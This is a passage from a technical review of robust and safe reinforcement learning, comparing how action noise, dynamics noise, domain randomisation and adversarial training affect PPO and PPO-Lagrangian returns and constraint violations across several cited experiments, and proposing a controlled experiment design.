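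Gu and colleagues test agents with the disturbance present in both training and testing ("in-training") or only in testing ("post-training"). Measuring the benefit of training with the disturbance requires both settings. Suppose PPO scores 100 without any noise, 60 when the noise appears only in testing, and 75 when it appears in both. Training with noise then recovered 15 of the 40 lost points. Comparing 75 with 100 instead would wrongly suggest that training with noise did harm. For the safety tasks, Gu and colleagues ran only the in-training setting, so their results can't show how much training with noise changed the number of violations.

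### Choices that change the result

A noise level of 0.1 means different things in different papers. Gu and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 directly to the action, while GS and colleagues scale the noise to the action's range. For a thrust between −1 and 1, a tenth of the range is 0.2, twice as much. The motor's limits also change the effect of the noise. If a policy commands full thrust and the simulator cuts off anything above 1, noise can only reduce the thrust. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the average thrust falls to 0.92, so the noise also weakens the robot's motor.

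Some disturbances shift the average environment away from the nominal one as well as adding variation. One setting in Robust Gymnasium draws gravity for a four-legged robot between 9.81 and 19.82 m/s², so gravity is never weaker than on Earth and is about 50% stronger on average. Normal gravity is therefore at the edge of the range a policy sees in training, which matters when the policy is tested there.

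In a fixed layout, a policy without noise may follow only one narrow path, so random actions can take it to many new states. When every episode has a new layout, as in Safety Gym, the policy already encounters many different situations, and extra noise may add less variety. Test results can also depend on the starting state. Glossop trained the agents from random starting states but tested them all from a single one, so the results may not hold for other starting states.

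The choice of cost budget can determine whether noise appears to affect safety. Suppose a policy's cost is 20 in every nominal episode and 60 in every noisy one. With a budget of 25, noise raises the share of episodes with a violation from 0% to 100%. With a budget of 100, the share is 0% in both conditions, and with a budget of zero it is 100% in both. Recent work on Safety-Gymnasium uses all three budgets. GS and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25 but evaluated it against a budget of 100, while *SB-TRPO* (2025) set the budget to zero for every method and reported the probability of a safe episode. Reporting the full distribution of costs lets readers apply whichever budget they need.

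Ending episodes at failure can make a worse policy look safer. For example, if a walking robot spends 5% of its steps in a danger zone, its cost over 1,000 steps is about 50, twice the usual budget. If strong noise makes it fall after 300 steps and the fall ends the episode, its cost is about 15, which is within the budget. Glossop saw a similar effect on reward, where SAC sometimes scored better under strong disturbances because it failed sooner and fewer steps counted against it. Safety Gym's original experiments avoided this by running every episode for 1,000 steps. GS and colleagues instead count an episode as a failure if the robot fails at the task or exceeds the budget.

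Finally, the result depends on whether the test samples actions from the policy or always takes the most likely one. AI Safety Gridworlds contains an extreme example, in which an adversary hides a reward in whichever of two boxes the agent seems less likely to choose. The Rainbow agent learned to walk into the wall between the boxes so that its random exploration moves would take it to one of them. This worked reasonably well until the exploration rate shrank towards 1%. Without exploration, the agent would never reach either box.

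Sampling actions also makes a noise test harder for some policies than for others. A PPO policy whose action distribution is still wide after training adds more of its own randomness to the test noise than one with a narrow distribution. Testing each policy with both sampled actions and the mode of its distribution would show how much of the difference in results comes from sampling.

### An experiment that would answer the question directly

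The most direct test would be to train the algorithms PPO and PPO-Lagrangian under four conditions: no added noise, action randomisation, dynamics noise, and both. Each of the eight combinations would need many training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the random draws.

Action randomisation and dynamics noise should be about equally strong, because otherwise a difference in their effects might only reflect a difference in strength. One way to match them is to take policies trained without noise and adjust each kind of noise until it raises the policies' average cost by the same amount, say from 20 to 40. The dynamics noise should also include pushes that the motors can't produce, since otherwise it may be equivalent to action randomisation.

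Every policy would then take the same set of tests:

- the nominal environment;
- the action randomisation and the dynamics noise from training, separately and together;
- stronger versions of each;
- changes that no policy practised, such as a heavier body, a control delay or a different arrangement of hazards.

A test with random pushes falls within the noise seen in training only for policies that were trained with pushes. The last two kinds of test fall outside it for every policy. For each test, the experimenters would report the return, the average cost and the share of episodes over budget, both with actions sampled from the policy and with its most likely action (the mode). The return is needed to identify robots that stay safe by standing still.

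The cost recorded during training can't replace these tests, because PPO-Lagrangian pushes it towards the same budget whatever noise a group trains with.

Comparing PPO with PPO-Lagrangian would show whether noise makes an agent more cautious only when it is also trained with a cost signal. In Safety Gym, the danger zones are only markings on the ground, and plain PPO's reward doesn't depend on them, so adding noise creates no direct incentive to avoid them. PPO-Lagrangian penalises entering a zone, which gives the agent an incentive to stay further away if its movements are unreliable. Solid obstacles can affect plain PPO even without a cost signal, because hitting one can slow the robot and reduce its reward.

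The group with both kinds of noise shows whether their benefits add up. Let $V_{ad}$ be the violation rate in one test, where $a$ is 1 if training included action randomisation and $d$ is 1 if it included dynamics noise. The interaction is

$$I = V_{11} - V_{10} - V_{01} + V_{00}.$$

Suppose 30% of episodes exceed the budget after training without noise, 20% after training with action randomisation and 24% after training with dynamics noise. If the benefits add up, training with both gives 14%, and $I$ is zero. If it gives 19% instead, $I$ is 5 percentage points, which suggests that the benefits of the two kinds of noise partly overlap.

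Another comparison group, trained without noise but with a tighter cost budget, would help explain any benefit of noise. For example, PPO-Lagrangian trained with noise and a budget of 25 might have a cost of only 15 in the nominal environment. A researcher could get the same nominal cost without noise by training with a budget of 15. If both policies did equally well under changed conditions, noise would have no advantage over a tighter budget.

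The main practical difficulty is running enough seeds. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated running robot trained with mild action noise averaged 182 falls across ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 267. Suppose the average and standard deviation are both 200 falls without noise, and noise halves the average but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. An experiment would need about 63 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

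The four training conditions reduce that number, because half of each algorithm's runs include action randomisation and half do not. If the two kinds of noise don't interact, about 32 runs in each of the eight groups are enough, or 256 in total. Ray and colleagues used 10 million steps for each point or car robot, so 256 runs of that length would take about 2.6 billion simulated steps. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take four times as many runs.

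Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment, and Gu and colleagues typically used three to five. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 test episodes for each condition but trained only one policy per algorithm in each environment. That many episodes measures the policy precisely but doesn't show what another training run would produce. Leike and colleagues trained with 20 seeds but discarded the worst quarter of the runs, partly because A2C was unstable. Safety experiments should keep those runs, since they may contain most of the violations.

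Existing suites can already supply much of what this experiment needs:

| Suite | Action randomisation | Dynamics noise | Main additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | Only after drinking the whisky | No, but the lava layout changes | Both kinds of noise, a cost budget |
| Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium | With a short added program | With changes to the simulator | Both kinds of noise |
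| safe-control-gym | Built in | Built in | PPO-Lagrangian, more complex tasks |
| Real-World RL suite | Built in | Varied physical parameters | Random forces, PPO-Lagrangian |
| Robust Gymnasium, safety tasks | Built in | Not listed | Dynamics noise, PPO-Lagrangian |

safe-control-gym can run all four PPO groups without modification. For the PPO-Lagrangian groups, a researcher could assign a cost of 1 to each step that breaks a constraint. Its carts and drones are simple enough that hundreds of training runs are practical, but they don't have to navigate around obstacles. Safety-Gymnasium is a better starting point for navigation tasks because it already has hazards, costs and random layouts, and researchers have trained both PPO and PPO-Lagrangian on it.

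## Does noise in training help PPO keep its performance?

Glossop and colleagues have run part of that experiment, but measured only return. They used safe-control-gym to train PPO at several noise levels and tested each policy at several noise levels. Training with noise usually made the policy worse, even in noisy tests. Other papers report that noise helps PPO, but some of them measure how well it learns in an unchanged environment.

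### A cart-pole with five kinds of disturbance

The task is to keep a pole upright on a cart and the cart at a target position. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the system moves away from its target. The score is the average reward per step over 25 test episodes of up to 250 steps each. Because the score doesn't depend on how long an episode lasts, dropping the pole early does not by itself lower it.

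Glossop and colleagues first trained four algorithms without disturbances. Two were PPO and SAC. The other two, RARL and RAP, train a policy against opponents that learn to disturb it. RARL has one opponent, which pushes the pole, and RAP has a population of opponents, which interfere with the actions. The finished policies then faced five disturbances:

- white noise, with a new random value at every step;
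- a step, which is a sudden change that lasts for the rest of the episode;
- an impulse, which lasts for two steps;
- a sawtooth wave, which repeatedly builds up and drops back at once;
- a triangle wave, which builds up and declines at the same rate.

Each disturbance could act on the pole, on the motor's force or on the sensor readings.

RARL and RAP had no consistent advantage over PPO. With a constant extra force on the motor, PPO kept an almost perfect score up to 5 newtons, and it also did best when the force followed a sawtooth wave. RAP did best with white noise on the motor, and RARL was slightly ahead when a lasting force acted on the pole. All four performed well under white noise on the motor or the sensors, but white noise on the pole steadily lowered their scores. The shape of the disturbance also mattered, since even a large impulse in the sensor readings did little harm, while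 a sawtooth wave there quickly brought every score to zero.

### Training with the noise

Glossop and colleagues then trained PPO and RAP with white noise for a million steps, and tested every training level against every test level.

| Where the noise acts | Effect of including it in training |
|---|---|
| Pole (dynamics) | Scores fall gradually as training noise grows, with small gains when the test noise is also strong |
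| Motor (action) | Little change, except for sharp drops at some high levels |
| Sensors (observation) | Scores fall to nearly zero as soon as training includes noise |

The policy trained without noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with strong dynamics noise brought small gains, but scores remained far below those in tests without noise.

One possible reason is that learning with noise takes longer. To check this, Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO with dynamics noise for 500,000, 1.5 million and 2 million steps. With longer training, the policies trained with noise got worse, and their small gains under strong test noise shrank.

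The paper suggests that the agent fails to learn the behaviour of both the cart-pole and the noise at once. But white noise has no pattern to learn, because each draw is independent of the last. The balancing robot discussed earlier suggests another explanation. Near the upright position a cart-pole is almost linear, so random pushes of constant strength barely change the best policy, but they make PPO's gradient estimates less accurate. This can't explain the collapse with sensor noise, because sensor noise does change the best policy. With sensor noise, PPO seems to have failed to learn the task at all.

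These results cover only one simple task, one shape of training noise and one starting state in the tests, but they agree with the Indoor-Training Effect, which appeared in very different tasks with Q-learning and SARSA.

### Varying the physics of the same cart-pole

Domain randomisation worked much better. In a supplementary experiment, Glossop and colleagues varied the pole's length and mass and the cart's mass while training PPO. The normal pole length is 0.5, and the ranges were 0.3 to 0.7 (narrow), 0.1 to 1.0 (medium) and 0.1 to 3.0 (wide), with similar ranges for the masses. The table shows the root-mean-square error from the target, so lower is better.

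| Test | No variation in training | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal physics | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Length and masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Length and masses × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Sensor and action noise | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

In the second row the pole length is 0.75, which is outside the narrow range but inside the medium one, and the error drops from 11.4 to 0.33 between them. The improvement under taps is more surprising, because none of these policies had practised with taps. A policy that can balance both short, light poles and long, heavy ones may have enough margin to recover from a push as well. (The 2.5 for sensor and action noise has a standard deviation of 6.0, so that improvement is less certain.)

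RARL's opponent also improved resistance to taps, but with a greater loss of performance when there were no disturbances. At a strength of 0.5, it cut the error under mild taps from 20.1 to 8.1 but raised the error without disturbances from 0.2 to 3.0.

Domain randomisation was less successful on a simulated drone that had to follow a circular path. PPO stopped improving while its error was still high, and the trained policy had a clear advantage only when the drone was lighter than usual. Glossop and colleagues suspect that the randomisation ranges are harder to tune on more complex tasks.

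### Noise that helps PPO learn

Rahman and Xue report large gains from Robust Policy Optimization (RPO), the method described earlier that randomly shifts the mean of PPO's action distribution during the update. The shift is uniform, by default between −0.5 and 0.5. (The paper's text describes it as happening before the agent acts, but the pseudocode applies it only in the update.)

A shift in the update can keep the policy from losing its randomness. Suppose, for example, that the policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and an action of 0.1 turned out well. If the update shifts the mean to −0.1, the action's probability density falls to 22% of its old value. PPO then makes the action more probable, partly by widening the distribution. If the update shifts the mean to +0.1 instead, the density rises to 1.65 times its old value, which is past PPO's clip, so the sample has no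 effect on the policy. For an action that turned out badly, the clip removes the sample in the first case but not in the second, where PPO lowers the peak of the distribution and so widens it. With a standard deviation of 1, the same shifts would change the density by less than 2%, so the pressure to widen is strongest when the policy is close to deterministic.

Across 12 tasks in the DeepMind Control suite, RPO's normalised return was more than three times PPO's. Part of that ratio comes from tasks where PPO had learned almost nothing. When the task was to make a humanoid stand, PPO's return after 8 million steps was 6, compared with 55 for RPO. The proportional gains were smaller on tasks where PPO had made progress. RPO raised the return from 124 to 292 for making a two-legged walker run, and from 519 to 700 for swinging up a pendulum. Each figure is an average over ten seeds.

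Shift limits between 0.1 and 3 often worked well, while a limit of 0.001 gave much the same results as PPO and a limit of 1,000 made the policy close to random. Ordinary entropy bonuses were harder to tune. A weight of 0.01 helped on some tasks, but at 0.05 and above the entropy grew without bound and returns usually fell.

The "robust" in Robust Policy Optimization (RPO) refers mainly to training. In one cart-pole simulator, PPO's return reached a good level and then fell as training continued towards 100 million steps, while RPO's kept improving. Rahman and Xue did not test the policies under changed physics or with disturbed actions, so their results don't show that RPO protects a policy after deployment.

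The same limit applies to time-correlated exploration noise, which *Colored Noise in PPO* (Hollenstein, Martius and Piater, 2023) tested in 20,480 training runs. An exponent $\kappa$ controls the correlation by making the noise's power at frequency $f$ proportional to $1/f^{\kappa}$. Larger values put more of the power into slow drifts. White noise has $\kappa = 0$, pink noise has $\kappa = 1$ and red noise has $\kappa = 2$.

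The runs covered 16 tasks, eight values of $\kappa$ and eight batch sizes, with 20 seeds for each combination. On average, $\kappa = 0.5$ was best. It performed about as well as the task's best value on 11 of the 16 tasks, compared with 8 for white noise and 7 for pink noise. But the best value varied widely between tasks. White noise was significantly better than $\kappa = 0.5$ for balancing a pole, while red noise was best for a point robot in a maze.

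Correlated noise may push mostly in one direction during any one run, in which case PPO's data no longer represent the policy it is trying to improve. Hollenstein and colleagues found that averaging over more parallel runs reduces this problem. The best $\kappa$ was 0.2 with one simulator, 0.5 with four, and 0.75 with eight to 32. The best results overall came from four simulators, which together supplied 8,192 samples per update.

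The score is the average return over the whole of training, so a method that reaches the same final policy sooner scores higher. Every test used the environment the agent had trained in.

### Training against an opponent

Action-robust training is meant to prepare a policy for changed conditions by having an opponent control part of the action during training and try to lower the return. Tessler and colleagues tested both versions introduced earlier, replacement and mixing. They used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, so their results are not evidence about PPO.

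They chose the settings on the one-legged Hopper, giving the opponent a 10% share of control, and reused them on other simulated robots. The tests removed the opponent and changed the robot's mass or replaced some actions with random ones. On most robots, both versions earned more reward than ordinary DDPG, with or without these changes. The replacement version did worse than ordinary DDPG at balancing a pole, perhaps because an opponent with that much control made the task impossible to learn.

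The opponent also served as a source of exploration. With the replacement version, Hopper policies trained without other exploration noise still beat the DDPG baseline. Tessler and colleagues then let the agent collect data without interference and used the opponent only in the updates. The mixing version kept most of its benefit, but the replacement version also needed the opponent to interfere during data collection.

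One advantage of the method is that the engineer chooses a single number, the opponent's share of control, instead of a range for every physical parameter. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* relates the replacement version to total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the opponent takes over on at most 10% of steps, the probability that the executed action falls in any given range changes by at most 0.1.

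### A worst-case critic for PPO

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, brought this idea to PPO without training a separate opponent. Their method, OA-PPO, adds a second value network that estimates the return if the worst possible disturbance $\delta$, up to a limit $\Delta$, alters every later action:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{|\delta|\le\Delta}\mathbb{E}_{a'}\left[Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\right]\right].$$

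The algorithm searches for the most harmful $\delta$ by following the network's gradient for 15 to 20 small steps. It then replaces PPO's advantage with a weighted sum:

$$\omega\hat{A}(s,a) + (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta^*),$$

where $\delta^*$ is the disturbance it found and $\omega$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose a precise action leads to a return of 10 normally and 2 in the worst case, while a steadier one leads to 8 and 7. With $\omega = 0.5$, the steadier action is better by $0.5 \times (8-10) + 0.5 \times (7-2) = 1.5$, although ordinary PPO would prefer the precise one.

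Nie and colleagues compared OA-PPO with plain PPO and with PPO-Noise, which adds uniform random noise to the actions during training. The table shows average returns over at least ten seeds. Actions ranged from −1 to 1, and the random and worst-case test noise had the same maximum size, 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the other two robots.

| Robot | Training | No noise | Random noise | Worst-case noise |
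|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | −114 |
| Ant | PPO-Noise | 2,760 | 2,387 | 58 |
| Ant | OA-PPO | 3,135 | 2,588 | 523 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 1,319 |
| Walker2d | PPO-Noise | 4,366 | 4,393 | 899 |
| Walker2d | OA-PPO | 4,705 | 4,650 | 1,936 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 1,473 |
| Hopper | PPO-Noise | 3,108 | 2,951 | 1,773 |
| Hopper | OA-PPO | 3,413 | 3,379 | 2,575 |

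Training with random action noise barely helped PPO, even in tests with the same kind of noise. The differences from plain PPO in the random-noise column are −42, +110 and +35, while most of the standard errors in the table are between 150 and 400. These results, from three harder tasks, agree with the older cart-pole result for action noise.

PPO's own exploration may explain why adding noise in training makes little difference. Uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.115. If the policy already explores with a standard deviation of 0.3, the added noise raises the total only to $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.115^2} \approx 0.32$, so plain PPO trains with nearly as much action noise.

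OA-PPO has the highest return in every column, but part of its lead comes from better learning. On Ant, random noise lowered plain PPO's return by 535 points and OA-PPO's by 547, so OA-PPO was no more robust to that noise and stayed ahead because it started from a higher return. Walker2d shows the same pattern, with losses of 41 and 55 points. Hopper was the only robot on which OA-PPO lost much less to random noise, 34 points against 264 for plain PPO. Under worst-case noise, OA-PPO lost less than plain PPO on all three robots, and its loss on Hopper was about half as large.

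The comparison between training methods is not perfectly matched because Nie and colleagues tuned the noise limit over different ranges, 0.05 to 0.20 for PPO-Noise and 0.1 to 0.3 for OA-PPO. OA-PPO also took almost twice as long to train for the same number of steps, although on Walker2d it needed only about half the steps to match plain PPO's return.

On Walker2d, worst-case noise harmed TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, much more than random noise did. TD3 scored 3,953 without noise, 3,465 with random noise of up to 0.4, and 2,492 with worst-case noise of only 0.1. A policy that does well under random noise may therefore still be easy to disrupt with worst-case noise.

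Random noise in training helped TD3 on some robots. On Hopper, random test noise lowered the return of ordinary TD3 by 1,010 points, but by only 73 after noisy training. On Ant and Walker2d, noisy training lowered the return under random noise. The method from Tessler and colleagues performed poorly in these tests. With its recommended settings and no noise, its return was 1,461 on the simulated runner HalfCheetah, against 9,745 for TD3, and 705 on Ant, against 5,548. It protected Walker2d against worst-case noise better than ordinary TD3 did, but its gains over DDPG without noise did not carry over to this comparison.

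### Does newer work on PPO confirm the cart-pole result?

For sensor noise, one recent experiment suggests that training with noise does help PPO keep its performance. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) trained PPO with and without Gaussian noise in its observations. The tests used six noise levels from 0 to 0.5, with five seeds and 100 episodes per level. On a simulated motorway, plain PPO's return fell from about 30 without noise to 10 at the highest level, where the policy trained with noise still earned more than 18. On a cart-pole, plain PPO's return fell from nearly 500 to about 160, and training with noise again reduced the decline.

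This does not necessarily contradict the collapse that Glossop and colleagues saw. Rodić's cart-pole task only requires the agent to keep the pole upright, while theirs rewards accurate positioning, which is harder with noisy sensors. The two experiments also used different actions and noise scales.

The thesis is weak evidence on its own. It gives the training noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, and is inconsistent about which version of PPO was most robust. It also reports that noisy training produced statistically significant gains, but its tables of significance tests cover only a version of PPO with memory. Its robustness score is another problem. The score divides each policy's average return by its own return without noise, so a policy can score well because its return without noise is low. On the cart-pole, the version with memory had the best score, but when there was no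 noise it earned 229 points less than plain PPO.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses an experiment in which PPO was trained on HalfCheetah without sensor or action noise, then tested with Gaussian noise at standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. Action noise did less damage than sensor noise at both levels, but its damage grew faster from the lower level to the higher, so a test at one level can mislead about the next. In the same experiment, adding noise to the reward during training improved the return in noise-free tests, though by less at the higher noise level.

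None of these newer experiments repeats the cart-pole comparison for dynamics noise. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative that leaves the simulator unchanged. After each step, its version of PPO searches a small region around the next state for the point with the lowest estimated value and uses that value to compute the advantage. It also penalises the value network for changing too sharply between neighbouring states, because one badly estimated point could otherwise make the policy too pessimistic.

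Chen and colleagues trained four policies per setting and tested them on 121 combinations of mass and friction, each from 0.2 to 1.8 times normal. On a cart-pole, the method beat plain PPO only when the parts had about half their normal mass or less. On Ant, it earned more reward than plain PPO when mass was normal or lower and friction was normal or higher. This range includes the unchanged physics, so some of the method's advantage comes from better learning, as with OA-PPO.

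## Does noise in training reduce constraint violations?

The tests of PPO across different masses and frictions measured only reward. *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2024) varied the same two properties and measured cost. It did not use PPO, but it is the most direct test of whether action randomisation in training reduces later violations. Some of the policies trained with noise were far safer than the one trained without it, and others were less safe.

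### Robots that practise avoiding hazards

Zubia and colleagues wanted a policy, the guide, that could later supervise another policy, the student, while the student learned. The guide controls the throttle and steering of a small robot from Safety-Gymnasium and has no goal to reach. Because a robot that stood still would easily meet its cost budget, the guide receives a bonus for the distance it covers.

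There are three tasks, each with walls that the robot must not touch:

- Task 1 has one hazard in the centre and a budget of 5.
- Task 2 has five hazards, which change position every 2,000 steps, and a budget of 8.
- Task 3 has eight hazards and eight vases, which also change position, and a budget of 25.

Some guides trained with mixing, where a share $\alpha$ of each executed action came from a random draw. Others trained against a cost-maximising opponent that supplied the same share of each action. A third group trained with an entropy bonus instead.

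The students use SAC and DDPG, but the paper does not name the guides' algorithm. Its settings include a replay buffer, which stores old experience for reuse, and a learning rate for a Lagrange multiplier. These suggest an off-policy algorithm with an adjustable penalty like the one in PPO-Lagrangian.

Zubia and colleagues then tested each guide on all 64 combinations of eight masses and eight frictions, ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. The table shows each guide's expected cost in its worst combination.

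| Weight of random noise, $\alpha$ | Task 1 (budget 5) | Task 2 (budget 8) | Task 3 (budget 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.06 | 843.2 | 353.3 | 635.0 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.17 | 780.8 | 692.8 | 725.0 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

In task 1, a weight of 0.29 cut the worst-case cost from 805.1 to 3.2, but a weight of 0.12 raised it to 873.5. In task 3, the 0.29 weight raised the worst-case cost and the 0.12 weight cut it. Only two of the 18 guides trained with random noise stayed within budget in their worst conditions, both in task 1. In tasks 2 and 3, every guide's average cost over all 64 combinations was also above budget.

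Most guides finished training with a safe policy and similar returns, so a test under normal physics would not have shown most of these differences. The exceptions were guides with an entropy weight of 0.1 or more, which did not learn a useful policy.

### How much of the difference is chance?

Zubia and colleagues warn that the table covers a single batch of guides, so it cannot show which noise weight is best. They measured each guide's cost accurately, so some guides really are more robust than others, but another training run with the same weight might produce a very different guide.

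The entropy results suggest how much costs can differ between apparently identical training runs. Guides trained with an entropy weight of zero should match those trained with a noise weight of zero, unless some other setting differed. The worst-case costs in the three tasks were 147.4, 668.7 and 892.7 for the entropy-free guides, compared with 805.1, 862.6 and 536.9 for the noise-free ones. In task 1, the two differ by a factor of more than five.

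Averaging over the six noise weights reduces the influence of any single guide:

| Mean worst-case cost | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise (one guide) | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| Random noise (six guides) | 440 | 391 | 571 |
| Adversarial noise (six guides) | 629 | 555 | 356 |

On these averages, training with noise did better in five of the six comparisons, but each comparison depends on a single noise-free guide. If the baseline in task 1 were the guide with a cost of 147.4, both kinds of noise would look harmful on average.

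There is a plausible reason why this noise could help with changes in mass. If the random draws average zero, a weight of 0.29 reduces the motor's average force to 71% of what the policy commands. Newton's law with a friction force $f$ then reads

$$m\ddot x = 0.71F - f, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m}{0.71}\,\ddot x = F - \frac{f}{0.71}.$$

On average, the robot responds to commands as if it had 1.4 times its mass and 1.4 times its friction. Training this way helps prepare it for a higher mass, but not for lower friction, which makes it slide further. When the guides later supervised students in task 2, the most difficult combination was a heavy robot on a slippery floor.

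A second off-policy study also suggests that changes made in training need to resemble those in the test. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested constrained policies in the Real-World RL suite under changed physics. Domain randomisation helped little when it varied a different property from the one changed in the test. Training against an adversary that altered the actions made policies safer in only some tasks and lowered their performance. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) describes the same set-up, in which the tests changed the length of a pole, the length of a walker's torso or the density of a four-legged robot's torso. The better-matched form of domain randomisation covered the middle half of the test range.

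### A robust guide can be a poor teacher

The guide is meant for use after its own training, when a student has to reach a goal with a mass and friction that the guide may not have encountered. The student chooses the actions until a step incurs a cost. The guide then takes over until the cost returns to zero. The student also earns a bonus, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier, for acting like the guide.

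Zubia and colleagues compared each student's cost at the start of training with that of a student learning from scratch. A change of −100% means a fully safe start, and a positive change means the guide increased the cost. The table shows three guides from task 1.

| Guide | Guide's own worst cost | SAC student, worst case | SAC student, average | DDPG student, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, $\alpha = 0.23$ | 2.3 | +46.7% | −52.3% | −71.2% |
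| Random noise, $\alpha = 0.29$ | 3.2 | +195.0% | −18.8% | −62.8% |
| Entropy weight of zero | 147.4 | +44.9% | −46.3% | −69.3% |

The guides in the first two rows are about equally robust, but in the worst case the SAC student trained with the second guide had almost three times the cost of a student with no guide. The guide in the last row is much less robust, but it was a better teacher than the second guide on all three measures.

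Zubia and colleagues point out that a policy that does nothing is safe almost everywhere but offers nothing to learn from, so a guide that takes more risks may be more useful. The handover rule may make a cautious guide even less useful, because the guide takes control only after the robot has entered a danger zone, and a guide that always keeps well clear of hazards has little practice at getting out of them.

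The DDPG figures look better partly because they are compared with learning from scratch, where DDPG may violate constraints especially often. Its deterministic policy can get stuck in a hazard by repeating the same action. To reduce this problem, the DDPG students trained with random noise at a weight of 0.75.

In a longer experiment on task 2, the robot had 1.5 times its normal mass and half its normal friction. This combination was the hardest for the average guide, though not for the guide trained with $\alpha = 0.29$. That guide's student was almost completely safe from the start and reached a high return sooner than the student of a guide trained without noise. Across all 64 combinations, a SAC student of the same guide had, at worst, a cost 86% higher than when learning from scratch.

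### How noise uses up the cost budget

A constrained policy normally has little margin for extra noise. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that if breaking the constraint would bring more reward, the highest-reward policy that satisfies the constraint uses its entire cost budget on average. (The proof lets the policy switch between two modes of behaviour.) Any disturbance that raises this policy's average cost therefore takes it over the limit.

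Training with noise can create a margin. Suppose a robot drives alongside a danger zone for 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, and every centimetre of extra distance from the zone costs it some reward. At each step, noise moves it sideways from its planned line by an independent Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the line is a distance $m$ from the zone, the budget requires

$$1000\,\Phi(-m/\sigma) \le 25,$$

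where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives $m \ge 1.96\,\sigma$, and the best policy keeps exactly that distance.

| Noise in training | Planned distance | Cost with 5 cm noise | Cost with 10 cm noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 9.8 cm | 25 | 164 |
| 10 cm | 19.6 cm | 0.04 | 25 |

The policy trained with 10 cm of noise almost never enters the zone when the noise is 5 cm, while the policy trained with 5 cm exceeds its budget more than sixfold when the noise doubles. Training with 5 cm of noise and a budget of 0.04 would give the same distance of 19.6 cm, but the robot would enter the zone only about once every 23 episodes, giving the algorithm few violations to learn from. Training with stronger noise avoids this problem because violations are common enough to measure.

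The same noise can make a task impossible within the budget. Suppose the robot has to pass along a corridor 30 cm wide with danger zones on both sides. Driving down the middle has a cost of 2.7 per episode with 5 cm of noise and 134 with 10 cm, and no other path through the corridor is safer. With 10 cm of noise, PPO-Lagrangian would raise its penalty until the robot entered the corridor in only about 19% of episodes, which brings the average cost down to 25. If the goal is on the other side, the robot would fail in the other 81% of episodes, and the mode of this policy would never enter the corridor.

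In this example, once the noise exceeds about 6.7 cm, the agent can no longer use the corridor in every episode and stay within the budget, so a small increase in training noise can turn a careful policy into an inactive one. If even standing still exceeded the budget, no policy could satisfy the constraint, and the penalty would keep rising until the reward hardly mattered.

On some tasks, agents exceed the safety limit even without added noise, leaving no margin for any violations that noise might add. *SafeExplorer* reports results for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, another constrained policy-gradient algorithm, trained without added noise and with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both met the limit on the two-legged HalfCheetah but exceeded it by up to 19 times on two four-legged robots, Ant and Go1.

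A robot can also fall rarely because it barely moves. SafeExplorer's own method adds to PPO a separate recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot leaves a region around its upright posture. With this region kept very small on Ant, the robot fell only 4 times in training but earned a reward of 990. With a region that grew during training, it fell 866 times and earned 2,698. In the standard version of Ant, a robot gets 1 point for each step it stays upright, so 990 is about what it would earn by standing still for a 1,000-step episode.

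### The price during training

On a real robot, every violation caused by training noise has to be counted against any later benefit.

*SafeExplorer* directly measures this downside. The researchers retrained their modified PPO on HalfCheetah for 8 million steps per run, with Gaussian noise added to every action. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Falls during training | Reward |
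|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 ± 211 | 4,609 ± 1,062 |
| 0.05 | 182 ± 267 | 4,212 ± 587 |
| 0.10 | 388 ± 329 | 2,813 ± 981 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 ± 1,807 | 1,863 ± 542 |

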